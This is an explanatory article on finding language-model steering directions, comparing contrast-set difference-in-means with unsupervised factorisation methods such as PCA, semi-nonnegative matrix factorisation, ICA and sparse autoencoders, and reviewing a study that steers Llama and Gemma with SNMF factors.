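# Finding steering directions by factorising model activations instead of building contrast sets

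## What is a steering direction, and how is one built from a contrast set?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, called the steering direction, to the model's internal state at some layer while it runs. The prompt and the weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same. For example, a well-chosen vector makes the model write more formally or refuse requests more often. The method usually needs less data than fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, and it adds little computation at run time.

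The hard part of steering is finding the vector. Researchers usually start from a contrast set, which matches examples that show a concept with examples that do not. They average the model's internal states over each group and subtract the average without the concept from the average with it. Factorisation needs no matched examples and can use ordinary text or text the model wrote. An algorithm approximates a large table of the model's internal states as a list of directions multiplied by a table of how much each direction contributes to each state. Someone then works out what each direction means. Researchers usually judge these directions by comparing them with directions built from contrast sets.

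### Activations, the residual stream and the MLP block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta often used in steering research, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because the updates depend on earlier tokens, the activation for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans.

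Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write its output as a sum:

MLP(h) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

Here h is the vector that enters the block. The number aᵢ is the value of neuron i, which the block computes by taking the dot product of h with that neuron's input weights and passing the result through a non-linear function. The vector uᵢ is the neuron's output vector, which training fixed and which has as many entries as the residual stream. So every neuron pushes the residual stream along its own constant direction, and only the size of the push depends on the text. (Many recent models compute aᵢ with an extra gating step, but the sum keeps its form.)

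The values a₁, a₂ and so on are the MLP activations. Any pattern across neurons translates into a direction in the residual stream. For example, a pattern with 0.8 on neuron 12 and 0.3 on neuron 907 becomes 0.8u₁₂ + 0.3u₉₀₇. A method can therefore search for patterns among neurons and still produce a vector to add to the residual stream.

### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector to an activation makes sense only if directions in activation space represent concepts, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Under the hypothesis, an activation h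 splits into a part along the concept's direction and a remainder, and the length of the first part measures how strongly the concept is present.

There is decent evidence for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers find single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and moving activations along those directions changes the model's behaviour to match. Some findings count against the strong version. Experiments on small recurrent networks found "onion-like" codes, in which different distances along one axis represent different things, and other work found concepts spread over curved surfaces. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false. Steering can still work in that case, because it needs a usable direction only for the concept at hand.

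A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps rarely matter if each text involves only a few concepts. They matter more in steering. Suppose the directions for "formal" and "legal" have a cosine similarity of 0.3 (1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular). Moving an activation 10 units along "formal" then also moves it 3 units along "legal", even if only formality was wanted.

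### Difference-in-means, step by step

The steering operation itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering direction and α is the strength. As Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) put it in describing their steering software EasySteer, a positive α enhances the concept and a negative α suppresses it.

To build v for formal replies, one first writes a set of questions and two answers to each. To "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" the formal answer might be "Certainly. We have moved your appointment to Thursday." and the casual one "yep, Thursday's all yours". One then runs every text through the model, records activations at one layer, and computes

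v = (1/N₊) Σ h₊ − (1/N₋) Σ h₋

which is the average over the N₊ formal activations minus the average over the N₋ casual ones. Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, of which one tracks formality and the other tracks length. If the formal replies give (4, 2) and (6, 4), their average is (5, 3). If the casual ones give (1, 2) and (3, 2), theirs is (2, 2). The steering direction is (3, 1): mostly formality, with some length mixed in because the formal replies happened to run longer.

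Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, for matched pairs, the difference of means is the constant vector v that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. It minimises the mean of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². The point with the least average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best v is the mean of the paired differences, which equals the difference of the two means. The theorem is about distances between activations and doesn't guarantee any effect on generated text. But this vector also beat the alternatives they tried, including the first principal component of the differences, on multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours.

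Steering also requires choosing a layer. Early layers tend to carry grammar and local word meaning, later ones more abstract content, and a direction added in the last few layers has little of the network left to affect. Middle layers are the usual compromise. Braun steers Llama at layer 13, as do Im and Li, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 of a larger model to leave half the network after it. The choice can substantially affect how well steering works. In *AxBench*, a benchmark covering 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that difference-in-means scored 40% lower at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B than at layer 10, and about half as high at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B as at layer 20.

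The token position at which researchers record activations depends on the examples. In multiple-choice data, the two sides differ only in the answer letter, so researchers record the activation there. Formality is not tied to a single token, and Wu and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of their examples. During generation, researchers commonly add αv at every new token.

The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of v. If v keeps its raw length, α = 1 moves the average casual activation exactly onto the average formal one. Wu and colleagues instead rescale v to length 1, so α must equal the distance between the two averages to produce the same shift. Strengths from different papers are therefore not comparable. Too small an α has no effect, while too large an α can push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on and make the text incoherent.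 Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths and found that instruction-following dropped steadily as strength increased, for every steering method they tried.

### How researchers score steered text

No word count can measure whether a reply is formal, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. In the AxBench rubric the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each of three scales: whether the reply expresses the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean,

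score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is 0 if any scale is 0. A reply with 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A reply that is fully formal and on topic but unreadable scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The order of operations matters as well. A method that produces perfect gibberish about the concept half the time, and fluent answers without the concept the other half, would look passable if one averaged each scale over replies first. Scored reply by reply, it gets nothing.

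Wu and colleagues pick the best strength α on half of the test instructions and report the score on the other half, so that tuning α doesn't inflate a method's score. In this evaluation, difference-in-means averaged 0.24 out of 2, compared with 0.89 for prompting the model to bring in the concept.

Studies differ in what they score. Shafran and colleagues have the model continue the phrase "I think that", which contains no instruction to follow, so they combine only concept and fluency. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps all three scales but reports the concept score separately and uses the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores to measure how much steering degrades the output. For formality, the judge seems fairly robust to the wording of its prompt. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of casual language, scores from two rewordings of the prompt correlated at about 0.77 with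 the original scores.

Three scales miss many of steering's effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. No activation steering method they tested expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt did without also doing more damage.

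### What a contrast set demands, and where it fails

To build a contrast set, someone must already have named the concept. This works for a concept like formality, but not for anything the model represents that nobody has thought to look for. Braun mentions the game-playing system AlphaZero, which developed strategies unfamiliar to human experts. No one could have written matched examples of those strategies in advance.

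Each new concept also needs its own examples, perhaps 150 pairs for a stable vector. Language models now write most of these pairs, which saves labour but makes their quality depend on the model that wrote them.

The subtler trouble is leakage. Suppose each activation is a sum of concept directions in varying amounts, as superposition suggests. Subtracting the averages then gives

v = (difference in average amount of the target) × (target direction) + the same product for every other concept

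As examples are added, concepts that vary at random between the two sides cancel out, but concepts that differ systematically remain. This is how length affected the formality direction in the toy model above, and real datasets have the same problem. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the positive examples, while the negatives were the steered model's replies to separately drawn instructions. The two sides therefore differ in author and subject matter as well as in the concept, and the vector can reflect all three differences. Yang and colleagues use a tighter design, in which one model writes both replies to the same instruction.

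Even careful contrast sets give uneven results. Braun investigated why in a master's thesis finished in June 2025 and posted in February 2026, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the "myopic" answer is to take the 10. Braun built a vector for each behaviour from 250 question pairs, added it at layer 13, and measured on 500 new questions how far the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers moved. The gap moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved the wrong way on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

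Two geometric properties predicted which behaviours would steer well. Both correlated with larger effects and with fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the overall vector v. When the differences point in scattered directions, they cancel and v is short. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The second is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the line through their means, which Braun measures as the distance between the means divided by the typical spread within each side.

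Braun also tried to repair the bad cases by changing the contrast prompts, adding instructions or worked examples in seven formats. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data will not fix it. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since all seven formats reused the same underlying questions. If it is right, it is a problem for factorisation too, because a direction found without labels goes into the same formula and shifts every activation by the same amount.

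The study covers one model from 2023, and its evidence is correlational. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the approach to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sides (r = 0.76). In artificial activations built around a known target direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well difference-in-means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This fits the leakage account, in which a contaminated vector steers less well than a clean one.

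By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relation, across 50 behaviours, between the quality of the steering and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations. The disagreement may arise entirely because the paper used the raw gap, without dividing by the spread. But it also rated how strongly the model's output expressed each behaviour, whereas Braun and Bhattarai and Alhanai looked only at the scores of multiple-choice answers. If this difference in tests explains the disagreement, the geometric predictors are much less useful for steering written replies.

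## How can factorising a matrix of activations give directions without labels?

Factorisation has no labels marking which activations show a concept, so it has to choose directions using an assumption about how concepts add up inside an activation.

Suppose one runs Gemma-2-2B over a large collection of text and keeps a million activations from one layer, each with 2,304 entries. Set side by side as columns, they form a matrix A with 2,304 rows and a million columns. Factorisation looks for two matrices whose product is close to A:

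A ≈ ZY

Z has k columns, and each column is a direction with 2,304 entries. Y has k rows and a million columns, and holds the coefficients. For the i-th activation this reads

hᵢ ≈ y₁ᵢz₁ + y₂ᵢz₂ + … + yₖᵢzₖ

Row 3 of Y therefore gives the amount of z₃ in each activation. After the calculation, a person or a language model labels z₃ by reading the texts with the largest coefficients in row 3 and naming what they share. If most of them are contracts, z₃ becomes a candidate direction for legal language, and one can test it by adding αz₃ to the activations during generation.

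The researcher still has to choose which activations go into A, and that choice can act as a weak label. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, sampled a million token positions at random from general text. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, instead collected an image-captioning model's activations for a single word, such as "dog", from images where both the model's caption and the human one contained it. Factors found from the "dog" activations can only describe what the model represents around dogs.

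### A good fit leaves the directions open

The obvious goal is a small reconstruction error, ‖A − ZY‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. A toy model whose activations have two entries shows why this isn't enough. It represents two concepts, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Three texts give the activations

2u = (2, 0), 2w = (1.2, 1.6), u + w = (1.6, 0.8)

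With u and w as the columns of Z, the error is zero. But the directions u + w and u − w do just as well, because 2u = (u + w) + (u − w) and 2w = (u + w) − (u − w). The same trick works on any factorisation. For every invertible k × k matrix R,

(ZR)(R⁻¹Y) = ZY

so ZR and R⁻¹Y fit exactly as well as Z and Y. When k is smaller than the number of entries, minimising the error does settle which k-dimensional subspace to use, but every set of k independent directions inside that subspace fits equally well.

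Reordering the columns is harmless, and doubling a column while halving its coefficients only changes the strength α one needs. But mixing columns matters because steering adds one column at a time, so adding u + w instead of u introduces both concepts.

Every factorisation method therefore needs a rule that excludes most choices of R. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write five methods from research on image models as minimising ‖A − ZY‖² and observe that they "only differ in their constraints". This is also roughly true of the four families that matter for steering.

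### Perpendicular directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another. Perpendicularity alone doesn't remove the freedom, since rotating a set of perpendicular directions gives another such set, so PCA also ranks them. The first component is the direction along which the activations are largest in total:

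z₁ = the unit vector z that maximises Σᵢ (z·hᵢ)²

The second maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to z₁, and so on. Strictly, PCA subtracts the average activation first, so the sum measures variance. Without that step, the calculation is the singular value decomposition (SVD).

On the toy data, the uncentred SVD returns (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, which are u + w and u − w rescaled to length 1. Neither is a concept of the model. The sums of squares along them are 9.6 and 1.6, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. The sum of squares is 8 along either u or w, but it reaches 9.6 along the first direction, which lies between them, because activations from both concepts contribute to it. The second direction must be perpendicular to the first.

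Subtracting the average makes the result worse here. The average activation is (1.6, 0.8), and the three centred activations fall on a single line, so PCA returns only the difference direction, u − w. Steering along it could still be useful if u and w were opposites, such as formal and casual language, because it raises one and lowers the other. If they were "formal" and "legal", it would make text more formal and less legal.

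### Coefficients that cannot be negative

The difference direction depends on subtraction, since the SVD rebuilds 2w as 1.79 times its first direction minus 0.89 times its second. If a coefficient measures how much of a concept a text contains, a negative coefficient is hard to interpret. Banning negative coefficients also removes many unwanted solutions.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in either matrix, became popular in the late 1990s through work on photographs of faces. When researchers factorised the pixel values this way, the factors looked like mouths, noses and other parts of faces, while PCA on the same photographs gave distorted whole faces. Without negative numbers, one factor can't subtract the excess in another, which favours small reusable parts.

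Activations have negative entries, so ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) doesn't apply to them directly. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, kept the restriction on the coefficients and dropped it for the directions:

minimise ‖A − ZY‖² subject to Y ≥ 0

This is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They derived it from K-means clustering, which sorts data into k groups and represents each point by the average of its group. K-means fits the same formula if every column of Y has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. SNMF allows any non-negative numbers there, so an activation can belong to several groups to different degrees. On the toy data, K-means with two groups must put u + w with one of its neighbours, which gives a squared error of 0.4, while SNMF reaches zero. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction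 and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes K-means coefficients as extremely sparse, PCA coefficients as dense, and NMF coefficients as in between.

Non-negativity rules out the SVD solution in the toy model, but u and w are not the only solution left. The non-negative combinations of two directions form a wedge, which Rocchi and colleagues call a concept cone, and any wedge that contains all three activations gives a perfect fit. The narrowest one has edges u and w. A wider one has edges (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (0, 1) is not a concept and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with w.

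Ding and colleagues give a small example of how wide such a cone can become. They factorised a 5 × 7 matrix with mixed signs into two directions, using both SVD and SNMF. The errors were nearly identical (0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for SNMF), but one SNMF direction was an almost even mix of the two SVD directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to each. The two SNMF directions pointed nearly opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.88.

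Adding a preference for few non-zero coefficients settles the toy case. With u and w as directions, Y has four non-zero entries: one for 2u, one for 2w and two for u + w. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as directions, it has five. No pair of directions can give fewer than four, because the three activations point in three different directions, so at least one of them needs two coefficients. Sparsity alone would not be enough, because the pair u and u + w also needs only four coefficients. However, that pair rebuilds 2w as 2(u + w) − 2u, which non-negativity forbids. Together, the two rules leave only u and w, up to order and scale.

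Parekh and colleagues combine them in this way. They add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients to the SNMF objective and cap the length of each direction at 1:

minimise ‖A − ZY‖² + λ Σ|yⱼᵢ| subject to Y ≥ 0 and ‖zⱼ‖ ≤ 1

In the toy model, the coefficients sum to 6 for u and w and to 7.2 for the wider cone. Parekh and colleagues extracted 20 factors per word and interpreted each using the images with the largest coefficients and the words that the model's output layer associates most strongly with the direction. The images and words often reflected the same concept. Shafran and colleagues apply SNMF to MLP activations, which also include negative values in many models. They make the directions sparse as well, so each uses only a small share of the neurons.

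### Directions that look least like a bell curve

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations are distributed least like a bell curve. A concept such as legal language is absent from most tokens and strong in a few, so its values cluster near zero with a long tail. Sums of many unrelated values are distributed more like a bell curve, so a direction that mixes concepts should look closer to a bell curve than one that isolates a single concept.

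ICA first subtracts the average activation and then rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, a step called whitening. Whitened data have no direction of greatest variance, so PCA has nothing left to go on, and the remaining freedom is a rotation. ICA picks the rotation whose coordinates sⱼ are furthest from a bell curve. A common yardstick, which Liu and Han use, is the function log cosh s. Its average over a standard bell curve is about 0.375, so one can write the objective as

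maximise Σⱼ (average of log cosh sⱼ − 0.375)² over all rotations

The three toy activations can't illustrate this because the amounts of u and w in them always sum to 2, so they are not independent. They are independent in the four activations 0, 2u, 2w and 2u + 2w. PCA again returns the sum and the difference. After whitening, the four points are the corners of a square. Along the sides of the square, every coordinate is 1 or −1, and log cosh averages 0.434. Along the diagonals, which are the PCA directions, it averages 0.389, which is closer to the bell curve's average. ICA therefore chooses the sides, which correspond to the amounts of u and w.

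Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how each assumption narrows the possibilities. If we assume only that activations are linear mixtures of concepts, R can be any invertible matrix. If the concept amounts are also independent with equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain. If at most one of the amounts also follows a bell curve, only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined. The last assumption is needed because, when all the amounts follow bell curves, the whitened data form a round cloud that looks the same under every rotation.

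Liu and Han also separate two vectors that are easy to confuse. The reading vector of a component is the one whose dot product with a centred activation gives the coefficient. The writing vector is the direction that the coefficient multiplies in the reconstruction, a column of Z. In the toy model, the reading vector for u is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to w and so ignores it. Its writing vector is u itself. Adding the reading vector to an activation would add 1.56 units of u and remove 0.94 units of w, so for steering one wants the writing vector. (In PCA the two coincide, because the directions are perpendicular.)

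### Few non-zero coefficients

PCA and ICA can't return more components than an activation has entries. Under superposition a model represents more concepts than that, and a sparse dictionary makes room for them by letting Z have more columns than rows. The rotation problem then becomes severe. With more directions than entries, almost any random Z can rebuild every activation perfectly, so only the coefficients can distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state the usual objective as

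minimise ‖A − ZY‖² subject to ‖zⱼ‖ = 1 and at most s non-zero coefficients per activation

They note that without a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients per activation, the problem has infinitely many solutions. With a limit of s, the true directions can be recovered, except for their order and scale, if s is small enough and the directions don't overlap too much. In two dimensions, a limit of two per activation would rule out no solutions, so the toy example had to count coefficients across all three activations. When activations have 2,304 entries, a limit such as 50 rules out nearly all solutions.

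The approach comes from neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers found that sparse dictionaries of natural images resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied it to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Without using labels, they learned one dictionary with sparse non-negative coefficients for all 12 layers of the language model BERT. One factor responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. A simple classifier given only that factor's coefficient at layer 4 could tell whether "left" was a verb. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 96.5%, about the same as that of a version of BERT given extra training on parts of speech. Yun and colleagues used the factors to interpret the model and didn't steer with them.

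The expensive step is finding the best few coefficients for each activation, for which no fast exact method exists when the dictionary is large. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network that guesses the coefficients in one step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form. An encoder computes the coefficients, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

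y = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Zy

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and b are weights that the network learns, and the columns of Z are the directions. Training adjusts all three to minimise

‖h − Zy‖² + λ Σ|yⱼ|

averaged over many activations. This is the penalty Parekh and colleagues use, and it stands in for the number of non-zero coefficients, which training can't reduce directly because the count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights. The columns of Z usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the network could double every column and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

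For the toy model, an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and b = 0 gives the right coefficients for all three activations. Its rows are the reading vectors of u and w, and the columns of Z are the writing vectors. Training with the penalty would make the coefficients slightly too small. For the activation 2u and λ = 0.4, the loss is (2 − y)² + 0.4y, which is smallest at y = 1.8 rather than 2. This shrinkage led to variants that limit the number of nonzero coefficients in other ways. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that direction.

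### The same activations with a contrast set

Difference-in-means needs labels, so suppose someone wants the direction u and has marked the activations that contain it, 2u and u + w. Their average is (1.8, 0.4). The only activation without u is 2w, and subtracting it gives

v = (1.8, 0.4) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.6, −1.2)

which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with u. Written in concepts, v is 1.5u − 1.5w, because the positive side contains more u and less w than the negative side. It is parallel to the second SVD direction. An unsupervised method with the wrong constraint and a supervised one with the wrong negatives have arrived at the same line.

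If the negative is a neutral text with activation (0, 0), the result is (1.8, 0.4) and the cosine similarity rises to 0.98. The remaining error comes from the half unit of w in one of the positives. A well-matched pair would remove this error too, because (u + w) − w = u.

SNMF with sparse coefficients uses no negative examples, so leakage from badly matched ones can't affect it. It recovered u exactly from the same three activations because the data happened to include one text with only u and one with only w, and no text had a negative amount of either. These conditions weren't specific to u, and the method also returned w. A reader would still have to work out which of the two directions they wanted.

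### When the data break the constraint

A real model need not satisfy any of these constraints. Concepts overlap, as Barez and colleagues point out, so perpendicular directions will often miss them. Concepts also occur together, so they aren't independent. If a concept runs both ways along one axis, as sentiment might, its amounts can be negative, and SNMF needs two opposite factors to represent it. Squires and Ravikumar prove guarantees that hold only if the activations arose in the assumed way, and they note that the usual formulation of SAEs lacks even these conditional guarantees. SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can return quite different directions.

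The most common problem is probably that concepts occur together. Suppose all three texts contain both concepts, with activations 2u + w, u + 2w and u + w. The non-negative solution with the fewest non-zero coefficients then uses the directions 2u + w and u + 2w, which need four coefficients, whereas u and w would need six. The first direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with u, but steering along it adds half a unit of w for every unit of u. If u is formality and w is legal language, steering towards formality will also make the text read more like a contract. The reconstruction error is zero, as it was when the method succeeded, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

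All three texts contain u, so one couldn't build a contrast set from them either. But someone who knows the target can write a new text that is formal and has nothing to do with law, whereas factorisation can only separate two concepts if one appears without the other somewhere in the text it receives.

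## Does factorising MLP activations with non-negative coefficients give directions that steer?

SNMF recovered both concepts in the two-dimensional toy model, but an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and real text may not separate concepts so neatly. Shafran and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether SNMF still works on real MLP activations. They posted the paper in June 2025 as *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and published it under its present title in July 2026. They factorised MLP activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and OpenAI's older GPT-2 Small. They also steered Llama and Gemma with the resulting directions and compared these with directions from SAEs and difference-in-means.

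A factor of MLP activations is a pattern of neurons that fire together, so its direction is always a weighted sum of vectors that the layer already writes. An SAE trained on the residual stream can learn any direction that lowers its loss, whether or not any part of the model writes along it.

For the input text, they sampled 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE directions with descriptions, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. The algorithm wasn't told which sentence belonged to which concept. But each concept appears in ten sentences and is absent from most of the other 190. Factorisation needs this pattern to separate concepts, and ordinary text isn't guaranteed to have it. At about 20 tokens a sentence, the 200 sentences give about 4,000 activations per layer, compared with the million that Liu and Han used for ICA.

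### How the algorithm runs

SNMF approximates the activation matrix A, which here has one row per neuron, by the product ZY, where Y has no negative entries. No formula gives the best Z and Y together, so the algorithm improves each in turn while holding the other fixed.

It starts from random numbers, with the entries of Z coming from a standard bell curve and those of Y from an even spread between 0 and 1. (Shafran and colleagues swap the two in their main text, presumably by mistake, since a bell curve would put negative numbers in Y.) With Y fixed, finding Z is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has an exact solution:

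Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small constant λ only makes sure that the matrix in brackets has an inverse.

To make the factors sparse, the algorithm next keeps the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons per MLP layer, so about 92 remain in each factor. For GPT-2 Small, which has a third as many neurons per layer, the algorithm keeps 5%. It then rescales each row of Y to length 1 and adjusts the matching column of Z to keep the product ZY the same.

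With Z fixed, the least-squares solution for Y could contain negative numbers. The algorithm therefore multiplies each entry of Y by a number that is never negative:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the others to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the negative entries and drops their minus signs. The product ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry.

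With one factor z of length 1 and one activation whose dot product with z is 4, the rule reduces to y ← y√(4/y). Starting from y = 1, this gives 2, then 2.83, then 3.36, approaching the least-squares answer of 4. If the dot product is −4 instead, the top of the fraction is zero, so y drops to 0. It stays there because the rule only multiplies y, which is also why Y has to start with positive entries. With several factors, ZᵀZ measures how much they overlap. Two factors that point in similar directions enlarge each other's denominators, which keeps both from accounting for the same part of an activation.

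After the last round, each factor z becomes a candidate steering direction f = W_V z in the residual stream, where the columns of W_V are the neurons' output vectors.

Alternating updates can reach different solutions from different starting points. Shafran and colleagues tried starting from K-means and from the SVD instead of random numbers, and average steering scores barely changed. At layer 23 of Llama, they were 0.47 with K-means, 0.41 with the SVD and 0.45 with random numbers. K-means mainly saved time, converging in about 1,500 rounds on average, compared with 3,300 for random starts. They didn't compare the factors themselves, so the three starts may have found different factors that steer about equally well.

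### Do the factors respond to the concepts in their labels?

Before steering, Shafran and colleagues checked whether each factor responds to the concept in its label. GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the tokens with the largest coefficients, then wrote five sentences that express the description and five neutral ones. The score uses the cosine similarity between the factor and the MLP activation at every token, and takes the highest value in each sentence:

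concept detection score = log (average over the five activating sentences / average over the five neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the factor responds equally to both sets. Using cosine similarity rather than a dot product keeps activations with unusually large norms from dominating the ratio.

More than 75% of factors scored above zero across the layers and models tested. With k = 100 in Llama, the average score was 2.99 at layer 0, fell to 0.81 at layer 12, rose to 2.35 at layer 18 and was 0.48 at layer 31. If the logarithms are natural, the typical ratio was about 20 at layer 0 and 1.6 at layer 31. Shafran and colleagues suggest that layer 0 scores high because its activations have passed through little attention and so mix fewer concepts.

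The share above zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction unrelated to its description should score above zero roughly half the time, and the test includes no random directions for comparison. The averages are better evidence, at least outside the last layer.

SNMF did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, or better. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that part of any advantage may come from labelling, because Y shows directly which tokens each factor helped to rebuild. SNMF also beat SAEs with the same number of directions trained on the same 200 sentences. This was a serious baseline, with 252 SAEs trained across various settings. Weak sparsity penalties gave directions that were active almost everywhere, and strong ones gave many that were never active. I read this as evidence that SNMF has the useful property of working with very little text, rather than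 as evidence against SAEs in general.

Raising k from 100 to 400 improved detection in most layers but worsened it in Gemma's layer 12, possibly because k had exceeded the number of meaningful concepts the layer represents in those sentences.

Detection is a correlational test, and a good score on it doesn't guarantee good steering. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) shows this with SAEs and sparse probes (classifiers that read only a few entries), using data in which the researchers controlled how often concepts occur together. The learned directions separated the concepts well by correlational measures, but steering along them often changed several unrelated concepts too. Layer 0 of Llama, for example, had the highest detection score but the lowest steering score.

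### The steering test

The researchers amplified one factor at a time while the model continued "I think that". The same steering strength α has different effects for different directions, so they adjusted α to reach each of seven target values of the KL divergence. This measures how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. They tried both the factor f and its negative −f, since some neuron groups suppress the concept that activates them.

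Each direction had eight completions at each of the 14 settings, or 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2, and each direction's score came from its best setting. With eight completions per setting, picking the best of 14 probably raises every method's score a little. The judge seems sound, since its ratings of 50 completions had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

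The SNMF scores for Llama, averaged over 100 factors per layer, depend on both the layer and the share of neurons that the pruning step keeps:

| Llama-3.1-8B layer | 1% of neurons kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Smaller neuron groups steered better at every layer, but the scores were still low. A completion with a middling rating of 1 on both scales gets an overall score of 1, and the best layer averaged less than 0.5. At layer 0, steering often expressed the concept but ruined fluency, because every later layer processes the change.

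In both models, SNMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested (0, 6, 12, 18 and 25 for Gemma). SNMF also "often matches or exceeds" difference-in-means. The abstract omits "often", but the weaker claim is safer.

SNMF's margins over the baselines can only be estimated roughly, because Shafran and colleagues plot the baselines' scores as bars without printing the numbers. Scores vary a lot between individual factors, with a standard deviation of 0.32 at layer 23. If two methods both have that spread and 100 factors each, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of about 0.045. A gap would have to reach about 0.09, a fifth of SNMF's score, before we could be confident that it wasn't noise.

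### Why the contrast baseline might do worse

Shafran and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which they expect to be worst in early layers, where an activation still mostly reflects its own token. The activation for "the" in a sentence about baseball hardly differs from "the" anywhere else, and averaging over the whole sentence mixes it with the activations for "pitcher" and "inning". SNMF can give "the" its own factor and keep it out of the baseball factor.

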